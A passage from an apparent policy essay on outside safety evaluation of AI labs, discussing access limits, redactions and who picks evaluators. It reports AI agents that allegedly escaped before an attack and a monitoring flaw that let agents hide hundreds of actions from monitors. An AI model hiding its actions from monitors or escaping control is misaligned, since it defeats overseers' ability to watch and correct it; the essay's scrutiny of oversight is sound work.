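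Ahmad has a point, because an evaluator who wants to know whether a model deceives people will learn more from its training records than from Slack messages. The messages matter more for finding out what people knew. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped before the July attack. An evaluator with only the models and logs might establish that the signs existed, but would probably need messages and interviews to find out whether anyone had seen them.

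Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot but concluded that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He noted that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job. That gap seems more serious than the lack of Slack access. The internal auditors in Schuett's proposal would do this checking, so OpenAI still has a reason to appoint some.

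A longer follow-up with Transluce, planned for early 2027, should cover part of the gap. The details aren't final, but it is due to last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

The newest report, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026), is less encouraging. Apollo reportedly says OpenAI narrowed the pilot. As a result, Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Researchers at Nightingale also thought the limits could prevent a definite finding. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and Apollo's own two reports should give a better account. Reporting an inconclusive result would be honest, but a company could easily misuse it by saying, truthfully, that outside experts spent four months in its offices and found no proof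 of subversion.

### What evaluators have published so far

Evaluators have published findings unfavorable to a company. In May METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February Risk Report and wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how people used its model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Five months later Anthropic gave METR its highest tier of access, so the critical review didn't end the relationship.

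Before its November announcement, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research each send one researcher to test its internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that the researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs.

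OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose where it had done so. The November agreements are better in this respect, because Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outside evaluators depend on a company's goodwill. OpenAI first planned to let METR and Redwood in for two days, but later extended their access to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according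 to Mother Jones.

METR and Redwood told Reuters that they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by the findings and said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. But they also said they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced what they wrote and redacted.

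This is similar to the problem a red team has with its manager. OpenAI could not cut METR's pay, but it could decide not to invite METR back, and other companies might do the same if they saw the evaluators as hostile. METR deserves credit for admitting this, because readers would have had no way to check if it had kept quiet.

Another METR project addresses a different source of pressure, the launch date. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals instead of before each release. Because no release depends on the result, there is less reason to rush the evaluators or hold bad news until after a launch. The companies still approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

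### Who chooses the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The organisations they have chosen are credible, and METR has criticised both companies. But a company may avoid the most critical evaluator by choosing a different one the next year, without interfering with any report. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

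The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that honest reporting depends partly on who chooses and pays the auditor. METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies they evaluate, so those companies influence them mainly by controlling access. OpenAI's short pilots strengthen this influence, because Transluce will be negotiating its next assignment around when it writes its first report. A two-year agreement that the company couldn't end early without the board's approval would reduce the pressure.

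The laboratories could also copy Gujarat's random assignment, with an outside body keeping a list of qualified evaluators and drawing one at random for each company. This would work badly at first because few organisations can do the job. A biosecurity group can't replace METR on a training run, and a randomly chosen evaluator would need weeks to learn the company's systems.

No such body exists under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of four safety measures. It is voluntary, although Trump has called it "morally binding". It doesn't specify how companies should conduct the evaluations, so a company could apparently comply by giving evaluators either full access for years or a few models for six weeks. OpenAI says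 in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic mentioned the accord when it announced METR's access.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until 2024, and colleagues offer a way to tell such arrangements apart in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define an audit as rigorous checking by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors verify the company's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. Besides released products, they should examine internal use of models, information security and how the company makes safety decisions.

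The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, and a higher level gives readers more confidence in the auditors' findings. The level describes the audit rather than the company's safety, so a dangerous company could still pass a shallow audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They treat the high levels as still needing technical preparation.

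Levels like these would make arguments over a phrase such as "employee-like access" less important. Evaluators could state in each report which level they had reached, so readers could compare Anthropic with OpenAI without studying their contracts. Transluce plans to do something similar on a smaller scale by describing its working conditions according to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions.

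Brundage and colleagues also want more audit organisations, stronger incentives for companies to accept audits, and standards that prevent audits from becoming a box-ticking exercise. The incentives may be the hardest part, because a company with a fault to hide has the most reason to refuse a deep audit, and a voluntary system allows it to refuse.

### What outsiders can't do for a safety team

Evaluators such as METR have some of the independence that internal teams lack. They have their own managers and salaries, and they can set their schedules without regard to the next launch. But they depend on the company for most other things a safety team might control. The company decides what they see and how long they have access, and none of the agreements gives them the power to stop a release.

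Outside evaluators don't set the laboratory's research agenda either. Apollo can report that nobody at OpenAI has a good test for a certain kind of subversion, but it can't assign ten OpenAI researchers to invent one or reserve the computing power they would need. OpenAI's current pilots don't cover research budgets, so an evaluator taking part in them might not even learn that a team had lost its computing power.

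Outsiders may help an internal team most by giving it another way to report its findings. If a manager at Anthropic cut a red team's result from an internal report, the testers could tell METR about it, and Anthropic couldn't veto METR's account of what happened. At OpenAI, the testers would have to be on the approved list or involve the company first. SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who reports a danger to an outside evaluator, so even at Anthropic the testers would rely on the company's permission. Anthropic could make that permission safer to use by promising in its employment contracts not to punish anyone for talking to an approved evaluator.
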